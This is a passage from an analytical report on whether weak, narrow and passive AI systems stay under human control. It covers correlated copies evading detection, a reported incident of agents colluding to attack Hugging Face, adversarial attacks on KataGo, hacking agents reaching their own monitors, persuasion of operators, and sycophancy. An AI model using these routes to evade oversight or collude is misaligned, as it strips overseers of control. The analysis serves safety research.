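Correlation between copies reduces the risk if a single success is enough to cause harm, but increases it if the harm requires many successes together. The expected number of successes is three in both cases, but independent copies would nearly always produce a handful, whereas perfectly correlated copies would produce 300 once in a hundred times. If a disaster required 100 of the 300 attempts to succeed, independent copies would have practically no chance of causing it, and correlated copies would have a 1% chance.

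Correlation can also affect detection. A 10% detection rate might mean that people have an independent 10% chance of noticing each attempt, or that their monitoring system detects one method in ten and misses the rest. In the second case, if all the copies use the same method, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever notices and the attempts continue to the end, which gives the 86% in the table. Measuring only the average detection rate would not distinguish the two cases. Real copies would presumably fall between independence and perfect correlation, because they share their weights but receive different instructions and information.

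### When numbers add up to skill

Numbers help most when failed attempts do little to set the group back and only the best attempt counts. A thousand mediocre burglars can try a thousand doors, and they need to find only one unlocked. But more attempts don't by themselves give a group more ability, so a thousand mediocre chess players who vote on each move may still lose to a grandmaster.

The same distinction applies to long plans. Suppose a weak agent has a 1% chance of completing each step of a ten-step plan. If one failure ruins the whole plan, its chance of success is 0.01¹⁰, so even 300 million attempts would almost certainly all fail. But if copies of the agent can save their progress and make 300 independent attempts at each step, the chance of completing all ten is about 60%. People who want to stay in control of weak agents should therefore make sure that failures set the agents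 back, for instance by revoking an agent's access after a suspicious action and undoing its progress.

Agents could also divide up the work and act together. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales observes that AI systems might eventually outnumber people if manufacturers put them in most phones, computers, televisions and cars, and that they might be able to seize power if they could coordinate. He thinks their willingness to cooperate with each other depends partly on whether they can do the necessary reasoning, whether people have anything to offer them, and whether they have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people. Weak agents might be incapable of the necessary reasoning, though copies of one model may predict each other more easily than strangers would.

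The Hugging Face attack shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorisation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A risk assessment that treated the agents as separate would have been wrong. We don't yet know how well many less capable agents would work together without a stronger system to direct them.

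Aguirre's cap on the computing power a system may use in operation offers some protection against this, but not much. His accounting method includes every computation that could affect a given output, so copies should count together if they exchange messages and separately if they never do. Even if each copy of a weak agent had a whole Nvidia H100 chip to itself, about 100,000 of them could communicate without exceeding the cap. He also suggests chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list. These would limit the size of a group more directly, although agents could perhaps still exchange text through ordinary servers.

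Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, they deprive people of the means to build a good life, such as food, shelter and social connections. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. A crowd of weak agents therefore seems much more likely to cause theft, sabotage and confusion than to radically disempower humanity. The argument that people can overpower such agents is stronger for preventing a takeover than for preventing this kind of damage.

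### Can people afford to switch the agents off?

People who notice a problem may be unwilling to stop the agents even when they can, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. A hospital might use a weak agent to schedule operations, order supplies and send out bills. The agent is worse at this than a good administrator, but it's far cheaper, and the hospital has let most of its administrators go. The managers then discover that it has been falsifying the stock records. Switching it off would mean cancelling operations for weeks, so they keep it running and check the stock by hand. The agent hasn't resisted them or deceived them about its off switch, and they have full authority over it, but they can no longer use that authority without cancelling operations.

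Competition makes this more likely. Aguirre notes that students, programmers and artists already feel they have to use AI because others do. A company that switched off its agents after a minor incident would be at a disadvantage to rivals that kept theirs running. People may also tolerate some misconduct from cheap agents even where no essential service depends on them.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and thinking. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has a reason to listen to them. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less, and people lose the leverage that kept institutions responsive. People might be unable to recover their influence, even if AI systems never rebel, their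 abilities never jump suddenly and no one takes power by force.

This argument only partly applies to weak agents. According to Jedlička's (2026) summary in *Why do we need social singularity?*, human influence declines as AI systems become more capable than human experts in many connected fields. Weak agents, by definition, don't surpass experts in this way. However, an employer deciding whether to replace a worker compares cost as well as quality, and most workers are not leading experts in their field. Dependence on AI could therefore become quite extensive while every agent remained weak.

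People could also lose influence before agents do much work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI, and only later with autonomous agents. These teams might outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less faithfully. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from what people want, even with a person involved in every decision.

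Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts like the one by Kulveit and colleagues leave out society's ability to fight back. In their scenario, each change makes the next one worse, and nothing counteracts them. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise, and come into conflict over it. They may react to a change they only expect, as customers do when they withdraw their money because of a rumour that their bank will fail. He adopts the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology makes new actions possible but people decide whether to take them.

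This objection is particularly strong for weak agents, because the people who want to replace them could still do the work at least as well. But Jedlička also lists lock-in, where earlier choices make later ones hard to reverse, among the social forces that will shape AI's future. People might resist only after the alternatives are gone. He claims that the future could branch in many directions, some of them violent, but not that people will necessarily regain control.

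In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic thinks power is more likely to become concentrated in a few people than to be lost by everyone. The critic points out that most shareholders know little about what their companies do, yet the companies still largely serve their interests. Companies run by AI could likewise make their owners very rich. A politician could also win votes by promising to end policies that left everyone else starving. One of the paper's authors agrees with much of this but can still imagine serious disempowerment even if the critic's assumptions don't fail completely, and adds that gradual disempowerment also makes an outright AI takeover more likely.

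If the critic is right, somebody could still switch the agents off, but the people harmed by them might not be able to. The argument from superior force treats "people" as a single party. The owner of a profitable fleet of agents and a person defrauded by one of them may want different things. Even today, a majority of voters could not quickly make a company turn off a particular data centre.

Another participant in the same discussion doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People who saw trouble coming could ask their AI systems what to do and then do it. The reply is that people often have conflicting wishes. Someone may prefer to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief, and an obedient system could respect that preference even as it led to disaster. The hospital managers are in a similar position,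 since this week they want the operations to go ahead.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and claims that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible agent accepts correction, and one that also helped its owners manage without it would be useful, since it could write instructions for its replacement or train new staff. But the owners would still have to pay for the replacement, and a competitor could still undercut a company that hired people again. Corrigibility removes the risk that an agent successfully resists being switched off, which weak agents were unlikely to do anyway.

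A more direct remedy is to keep alternatives to the agents available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures, and proposes judging delegation by whether people can reverse it in practice rather than whether they have a formal right to. This is easier with weak agents because, by definition, some human experts can do better. That advantage may not last, because beginners become experts by doing routine work, which a cheap, mediocre agent would take over first.

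An operator could test whether it can manage without its agents by switching them off for a day every few months, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. A one-day test could miss some of its dependence on them, since an organisation can postpone a day's work more easily than a month's. But if a hospital couldn't get through even one day, its managers couldn't rely on the off switch, however bad the agent was at its job.

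## Narrow superhuman agents: are they predictable and confined?

Aguirre separates three things about a machine that can be predictable. Its scope is the range of domains in which it works, its behaviour is the sort of thing it does there, and its results are its particular outputs. Conventional software usually has predictable scope and behaviour, even when people run it because they can't work out the result themselves. In Aguirre's example of a chess program, only the moves are unpredictable. With a general model such as GPT-4, all three can be unpredictable. OpenAI trained it to generate text accurately, and it developed abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen.

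Surprising results come partly from skill. Anyone who could foresee every move of a superhuman chess program could play those moves and match it. Aguirre worries more about training that produces unexpected kinds of ability, which shouldn't happen with a narrow system. People can also predict that the chess program will win, even though they can't predict each move. So anyone who relies on a narrow superhuman agent expects it to stay in its domain, to do the usual kinds of things there, and to do them well. The last expectation is easy to overlook because the word "superhuman" seems to guarantee it.

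### What confines a narrow system

The most dependable restraint is the set of available actions. A Go program can place a stone on one of the board's 361 points or pass, and the software that runs the game rejects anything else. If that software has no flaws, the limit holds no matter what the program has learned, even if its training went badly wrong.

The training objective also confines a system, because developers who reward a program only for winning at Go give it no practice at anything else. Aguirre notes that such a program pursues the same goal in use as in training, whereas a chatbot gets many of its goals from its users. But an objective does little to rule out unacceptable means. If developers reward a trading program purely for profit, nothing in its training discourages it from manipulating prices when that is profitable.

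A narrow system's lack of knowledge also restrains it. A chess program has no information about its operators, its off switch or the computer it runs on, so it can't plan to interfere with them. Lack of knowledge works well as a restraint in board games, but many useful domains require knowledge of the wider world. Aguirre concedes that driving, though "nominally a narrow task", requires extensive real-world knowledge to be reliable enough, and some developers build narrow products on general models. A self-driving car is confined mainly because it can only steer, accelerate and brake.

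### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of whether narrow superhuman systems perform as expected, because the domain is closed and nobody disputes the machines' skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and each step of the search is called a "visit". With 4,096 visits per move, it plays much better than the best humans.

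The researchers trained an adversary program through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. It could query that network about any position but couldn't inspect the weights. Because an untrained adversary would almost never beat KataGo, it first played early versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

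The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points under computer Go rules, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass prematurely, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

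They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from just under 60% to a little over 80%. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

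The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage so large that a human professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone.

Aguirre's distinction held in this case. KataGo only ever placed stones and passed, so its scope and behaviour were as predicted, but its performance was not. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

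The failures also show why a good record can mislead. Suppose one opponent in 1,000 knows the ring attack and wins 97% of the time, while all the others always lose. KataGo will lose about 0.1% of its games. If every opponent learns the attack, it will lose 97% of them, even though the program hasn't changed. A probability of failure therefore depends on the conditions a system faces as well as the system itself, and a developer who cites one in a safety case needs to consider who might be trying to make the system fail.

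### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games (at first 0.08%) from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it could win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

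In one of their defences, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. The other defence was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's network type made it vulnerable. The table gives the success of newly trained adversaries that used some form of the ring attack.

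| Program attacked | Defence | Adversary's wins | Visits per move by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that also covered newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after the arms race | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
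| New program | Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the defences, because the researchers spent different amounts of computation on the adversaries and the new program was weaker than KataGo. More search helped the December 2023 version of KataGo, cutting the success rate against it from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit institute FAR.AI. But that version also had a new weakness that didn't involve a ring. In a "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, expecting to take one back when the rules prevented it, and it lost 91% of games at 512 visits.

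Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but none of their defences withstood an adversary trained to get around it. Human players found the variants of the ring attack much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The researchers suspect that the weakness comes from the training method, in which a program learns mostly by playing itself and so may never meet an opponent with different habits. They think that training against a much larger collection of attacks, or training in other ways, might eventually produce a robust Go program.

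The adversaries could practise for as long as they liked against a program that never changed, which real attackers may not be able to do. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. But Go should be one of the easier domains to secure, because players have few legal moves, every training game is a contest, and KataGo is far stronger than humans. I would not expect a superhuman agent in a messier domain to have fewer hidden weaknesses. People who want to stop a narrow agent could even exploit such a weakness, but only if they find it in time.

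### Narrow competence and narrow effects

KataGo's defeats harmed nobody, because nothing outside the board depends on a game of Go. A system that can do only a few kinds of things has narrow competence, but its effects are narrow only if its actions can change just a small part of the world. For example, a program that opens and closes a dam's gates has extremely narrow competence but could flood a town.

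Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems requires a fixed and limited scope of "tasks and operations", which tests how narrow a system's competence is, not how narrow its effects are. Programs that only play board games are narrow in both ways, so they can't show whether limiting competence is enough. They also aren't strongly autonomous in Aguirre's sense, so they aren't examples of the combination he permits, autonomy and superhuman capability without generality. Trading bots and self-driving cars test the argument better because they do count as autonomous.

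On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes, an event now known as the flash crash. Share indices had already been falling that day and dropped a further 5–6% in minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

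A large sale by one investment firm did much to set it off. The passages quoted by Mother Jones (2010) describe a program the firm used to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". This rule is sensible if high volume means many people want to buy.

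That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were adding to the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account, quotes official figures showing that in 14 seconds these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At the program's 9% rate, that volume would justify selling about 2,430 more contracts, over ten times as many as the traders had absorbed. This is only a rough illustration, because the real program worked from a whole minute's volume. A rule that measured demand by volume could thus keep selling when almost no buyers were left.

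The sale also disrupted other markets within minutes. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap contracts and sold shares, which pushed share prices down too. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010) emphasised that "there was no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had already made investors nervous. The selling program contributed to the disruption without leaving its domain, because it could only sell contracts.

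In the second case, one firm's software did the damage by itself. On 1 August 2012, a program at the brokerage Knight Capital began sending faulty orders when the American market opened. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had moved some code in 2005, breaking a function it no longer used but had left in place. An incorrectly installed update later activated this function. The program then couldn't detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In 45 minutes it sent over four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

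That comes to about 19,000 orders for each one a customer placed, and a loss of roughly $10 million per minute. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The firm also had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those coming in.

Both trading programs were conventional code and were superhuman only in speed and volume, so they give no evidence about whether a learned agent would try to evade control. They do show that an agent can stay within its domain, not resist its operators, and still cause great damage before anyone intervenes. A learned agent could do the same, and it could also have hidden weaknesses like KataGo's.

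Limits on effects would have capped Knight's losses whatever was wrong with the code. Suppose independent software had blocked any order that took the firm's total holdings above $50 million, and prices had moved against it by at most 10% before staff closed the positions. Knight would have lost at most $5 million on those holdings, apart from trading costs. This bound depends on the limit working and on the assumption about prices, but nobody needs to understand the trading program to calculate it. The bound does not cover losses to other people, which mattered more in the flash crash.

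### Counting failures on the road

Driving is a fixed domain where failures are small and frequent enough to count, so a regulator can learn how often a car crashes without understanding its neural network. The benefits could also be considerable, but the Future of Life Institute overstates them when it claims that Tool AI can save "millions of lives per year on roads", since about 1.2 million people a year die on the world's roads.

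Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently of one another, at an unknown but constant rate of *λ* per mile. The probability of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*). If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can ask how high the rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, which gives *λ* ≈ 3/*n*.

A fleet that had driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash would therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Estimating the rate of less serious crashes takes less driving, because they are more common. If a fleet had two crashes with injuries in 10 million miles, the same kind of calculation would put its rate of such crashes below about 0.63 per million miles. Both records are invented to show how the method works, and assessing a particular company's cars would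 require its actual counts.

A bound like this meets Aguirre's demand for a number and a reason to believe it, without anyone having to predict a single manoeuvre. But it assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. We can learn little about driving in snow from a record of dry, sunny streets, and new software may make the old miles less relevant. Comparisons with human drivers also have to use similar roads, since motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

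The calculation also assumes that crashes are reasonably independent. Thousands of cars may run the same software, so a faulty update could make many of them fail on the same morning. Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody is searching for ways to make the cars fail. KataGo had an excellent record against opponents who were simply trying to play well. Someone who discovered a pattern of road markings that reliably confused a car could likewise turn a very rare failure into a common one.

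Finally, society has to be able to tolerate the failures that occur while the evidence accumulates. A car crash affects few people, and investigators can learn from it before the next one. Counting failures would not work for the American nuclear standard of less than one meltdown in a million years of operation, because regulators would need about three million reactor-years without a meltdown to support that rate. Nuclear engineers have to calculate the risk from what they know about the plant's components instead, and nobody understands a large neural network in comparable detail.

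A fixed domain makes measurement much easier, because testers know which situations to cover. But the measured guarantee for driving also depends on each crash doing limited harm. A superhuman agent that controlled a continent's electricity supply might have an equally fixed domain, but its operators could not allow several continent-wide blackouts in order to estimate how often they occur.

### Domains with power over everything else

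Aguirre thinks developers could probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task. Such a system would not necessarily need much computation. AlphaFold, for example, used about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Caps on computing power might therefore do little to stop developers from building narrow systems in domains where superhuman skill gives power over the rest of the world.

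Hacking is perhaps the clearest example, because its purpose is to gain access that nobody has granted, and each success gives the agent more actions it can take. An agent that did nothing but hack could get into banks, hospitals and power stations without leaving its domain. It could also get into the computers that monitor it and the software that can switch it off. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not narrow, but a narrow hacking agent could have carried out the same attack while doing exactly what its developers trained it to do.

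Weapons are more varied. AI already beats people at racing drones, and an armed drone needs few skills beyond flying, finding a target and firing. Its effects still have physical limits, such as its range and the size of its warhead. A system that advised on or controlled the launch of nuclear missiles might have only one possible action and no such limits. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that any AI in weapons or military command must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not". But his tiers have no separate category for a narrow agent that controls a weapon.

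A persuasive agent that can only choose words and pictures can still have large effects on the world, because people respond to words by spending money, voting and giving away passwords. The agent also needs to know a great deal about people to persuade them well, so it can't be confined by keeping it ignorant of them. It might even be able to persuade its operators to leave it running.

Aguirre lists personalised persuasion and manipulation among the significant threats from the AI his proposal would permit. Social media companies already use AI to choose what each person sees next. He expects them to start generating material that one particular person will find compulsive, and to improve it using that person's reactions. These recommendation systems have a narrow task and a simple objective. Aguirre writes that society's failure to control them so far "does not bode well".

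AI research may belong on this list. An agent that was superhuman only at designing AI systems would stay within a recognised technical field, but the systems it designed could be general and autonomous. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that governments should forbid some intrinsically dangerous kinds of AI development, including systems that can improve themselves autonomously. This ban would apply even to narrow systems.

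The table compares the restraints in different domains.

| Domain | Actions directly available | Knowledge of the wider world | How far one failure can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Place a stone or pass | None | Nowhere beyond the game |
| Driving | Steer, accelerate, brake | Considerable | Usually the people nearby, unless many cars share a fault |
| Share trading | Place and cancel orders | Some | Other firms and markets |
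| Hacking | Run commands on computers | Considerable | Any system the agent can reach |
| Persuasion | Choose words and pictures | Extensive, especially about people | Anything the audience can do |

A narrow agent that can only hack or persuade can still use that skill to affect almost everything else, so staying in its domain does little to limit its effects.

### Can governments regulate dangerous domains by use?

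A defender of narrow AI can answer that a hacking agent and a chess program would face different rules. Aguirre would apply more scrutiny to especially risky uses, such as expert virology. Governments already license drivers, brokers and arms manufacturers under different rules, and they could do the same for different kinds of AI. The developer of a hacking agent might also be unable to provide the bound on major harm that the risk tiers require.

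Narrowness makes this kind of regulation easier. A car regulator knows what a self-driving car is for, which tests to run and which injuries to count. A general agent might both book holidays and trade shares, and no single authority would be responsible for everything it did. A predictable scope helps officials decide which dangers to examine, though it doesn't make a system safe.

Knight Capital is a useful test of regulation by use, because a suitable rule already existed. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, required brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market, whether a person, a simple program or a neural network chose the trades. Knight didn't have adequate controls, and the SEC took action only after the loss. The firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. That was less than 3% of what the error had cost it, so the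 loss was presumably the stronger deterrent.

The rule failed because a firm broke it, which doesn't show that the rule itself was wrong. In other domains, though, the developer won't necessarily suffer most of the harm. A company that sells a persuasive agent may profit from its effects. A criminal with a hacking agent will ignore rules on its use, so governments would have to restrict who can build or obtain one. Regulators would also need to list the dangerous domains in advance, and they might not have foreseen that selling index contracts needed a volume rule.

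A narrow hacking agent could qualify for the liability scheme's safe harbour because its scope could be fixed and limited. Its developer would then face only ordinary liability, which offers little protection if the damage is irreversible or nobody can trace it. Legislators could close this gap by requiring narrow effects as well as narrow competence. A developer would then have to show how much harm the agent could do before someone stopped it.

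### Limited reach

Such a developer could begin with a simple estimate:

greatest harm ≈ harm per minute × minutes until someone stops the system.

Knight's program lost about $10 million per minute for 45 minutes, so stopping it after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million if losses had built up evenly. This estimate fails when harm accelerates or a single action is catastrophic. Catastrophic actions need to be impossible or require someone's approval. Neither a quick response nor a block on certain actions requires the agent to be unskilled, and more skill would have made KataGo and Knight's program safer.

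The confinement argument therefore depends most on limited reach, meaning that the agent can't interfere with its operators or its off switch, and that the worst it can do within its domain is tolerable. Limited skill outside the domain also helps. An agent that knows nothing about computer networks is unlikely to get around the software that limits its orders, whereas a superhuman hacking agent might.

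A narrow agent does not necessarily have limited reach, so the developer may have to add limits. Some limits also reduce autonomy. If a broker requires a person to approve every large trade, the trading agent becomes safer partly because it no longer takes its most consequential actions alone. A spending limit enforced by separate software, by contrast, still lets the agent act freely below the limit. In domains where even small actions can have enormous effects, human approval may be the only restraint available, and the safety of a narrow agent then depends on how well people judge its proposals.

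## Passive general superhuman systems: does human direction suffice?

A passive general system depends on human judgement more than any other permitted system. It can recommend a drug, a merger or a military strike, but nothing happens until a person approves it. According to the argument from human decision, people therefore stay in control, whatever the system is like inside.

Aguirre also requires people to stay centrally involved, as he thought they were with most AI systems when he published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025.

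Software that automatically carries out a system's answers can turn the system into an agent. Even if the system stays passive, human direction keeps it under control only if people can judge its answers, are not steered by them, and keep making the decisions themselves.

### Tools and oracles

The idea of building AI as a tool instead of an agent is older than the systems it now applies to. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a small charity that wanted to give superhuman AI goals that suited humanity. He thought the charity's approach would probably end in disaster even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design, because a small error could be fatal and nobody could test the design first.

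Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he can. It scores many routes and displays the best one, and he can then change the settings, follow the route or ignore it. In his description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best serve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can leave the action to people. Karnofsky added that such a tool has no wants, and therefore no reason to trick anyone.

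Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that a program that only displays suggestions is easy to describe in English but much harder to build safely. A superhuman planner has far too many possible plans to list, and a readable explanation of a good plan leaves almost everything out, so the program has to select what to tell the user. If it selects whatever would give the user the most accurate beliefs, it is choosing words for their effect on the user's mind. If it selects whatever would lead to the best outcome, it may tell the user something false that produces good results.

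Karnofsky's distinction works well for Google Maps, because displaying a route takes little selection, but less well for a chatbot, whose whole output is a selection of words. Developers also train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, so a chatbot that never acts may still have learned to produce a certain effect on people.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed that an oracle might have goals of its own, and suggested precautions. For example, operators could put the same question to several oracles with different code and information, and look at the answers only if they agreed. He also warned that an oracle could give immense power to whoever asked the questions.

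Aguirre's safe harbour is closer to Bostrom's idea than to Karnofsky's. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act. It may still have goals, or something that works like goals, and they may influence its answers.

### Answering without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and some means of acting. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would be intelligent but have no goals and hardly any means of acting besides its answers.

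An ordinary language model learns to continue text written by people, who have goals, tell lies and make mistakes. If its training texts contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would record as fact only that somebody wrote the sentence. Whether the sentence is true would be a separate unknown, and its truth would be one of several possible reasons somebody wrote it. Users could then ask whether the claim is true and get an answer that differs from what a person would say.

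One part of the system, the world model, would propose theories to explain the recorded facts, and weigh them by how simple they are and how well they fit. Another part, the inference machine, would use the theories to estimate the probability of an answer:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory),

where the sum runs over all the theories. For example, suppose two theories of a disease have probabilities of 70% and 30%. A drug has a 90% chance of working if the first theory is true and a 20% chance if the second is. The system should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

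The lack of goals depends partly on 69% being the only correct answer. If several answers were equally good, a system with a hidden goal could choose the one that best served that goal. Questions with contradictory assumptions have no single correct answer, because the assumptions have a probability of zero and the formula for conditional probability then divides zero by zero. Any answer fits, so the system should refuse these questions.

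Other parts of the design serve the same purpose. The training data would be fixed, much as Karnofsky wanted for his tool, so nothing that happened after an answer could reward or punish the system. The system would remember nothing between questions. A theory could in principle contain a hidden agenda, but each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting probability, so an agenda that took ten bits to describe would make the theory about a thousand times less likely.

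A real neural network can only approximate the correct probabilities, and some of its errors might be dangerous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound this risk by requiring "consequence-invariant" training, in which developers never reward or select a version of the system because of what its answers cause. Even choosing the version whose forecasts were most accurate after release would break this rule, because it could favour versions that steer events. The usual way of training chatbots also breaks it, because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. One result is sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

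Their main theorem has the form

probability of a dangerous system ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems at any training score among networks with random weights. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They argue that *R* is tiny because the disasters they consider would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. If a disaster took 20 particular mistakes, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But mistakes in a neural network are often related, so one flaw might produce all 20. *C* should be small because consequence-invariant training never directly rewards danger, though it could still favour dangerous systems by accident.

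The paper states what Scientist AI's data must look like but doesn't provide a finished method for preparing the data. Its bound is therefore a promising argument about a design, but it doesn't yet supply the number Aguirre asks for. The bound also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, or agents that people build from the system. *AI Safety* (2026) would also use Scientist AI to monitor agents, and combines it with independent verification and operational controls. Even a perfectly disinterested adviser could be wrong, and people could trust it too much.

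### Can people judge the answers?

Mathematics is the most favourable case, since a proof can be far easier to check than to find. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

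A small, well-tested program checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones, so nobody needs to trust the model or follow its reasoning. People still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem may be useless to them. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and a specialist can judge it without knowing how the model found the proof.

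A manuscript without a formal version needs a referee who can follow the whole argument. If one referee spent two weeks on each of 722 manuscripts, the reviews would take nearly 28 years. Reviewing a superhuman model's work could be harder, because its errors may be of a kind that experts haven't learned to look for. Mathematicians can rely on some of the model's results almost immediately, but may have to study others for a long time.

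Even a single problem can have one part that is easy to check and another that is hard. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube by making the moves, but checking that no shorter solution exists is a difficult problem in computer science.

Most advice has no formal proof, but people can test some of it. Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that claims a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Biologists might not follow the reasoning, but they could make the protein and test it, given time, money and a safe way to do so. Other advice is hard to judge even after people have acted on it. If a government follows a recommendation on interest rates and unemployment falls, it may never find out what would have happened otherwise.

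Explanations help, but people can easily overestimate how much. Yudkowsky pointed out that the full reason for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A summary short enough to read might leave out whatever made the move good. Scientist AI would support an answer with a set of statements, each with its own probability, so users could look for the weak ones. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might contain beliefs it can't express in words. Getting a model's answers to reflect what it has learned is a general problem that researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge".

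People can therefore use superhuman answers safely when they can check them without relying on the system's reasoning. They are least likely to be able to do this in urgent, one-off decisions, where superhuman advice would also be especially tempting.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an accurate forecast can change what it describes. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 10% chance, customers stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should give.

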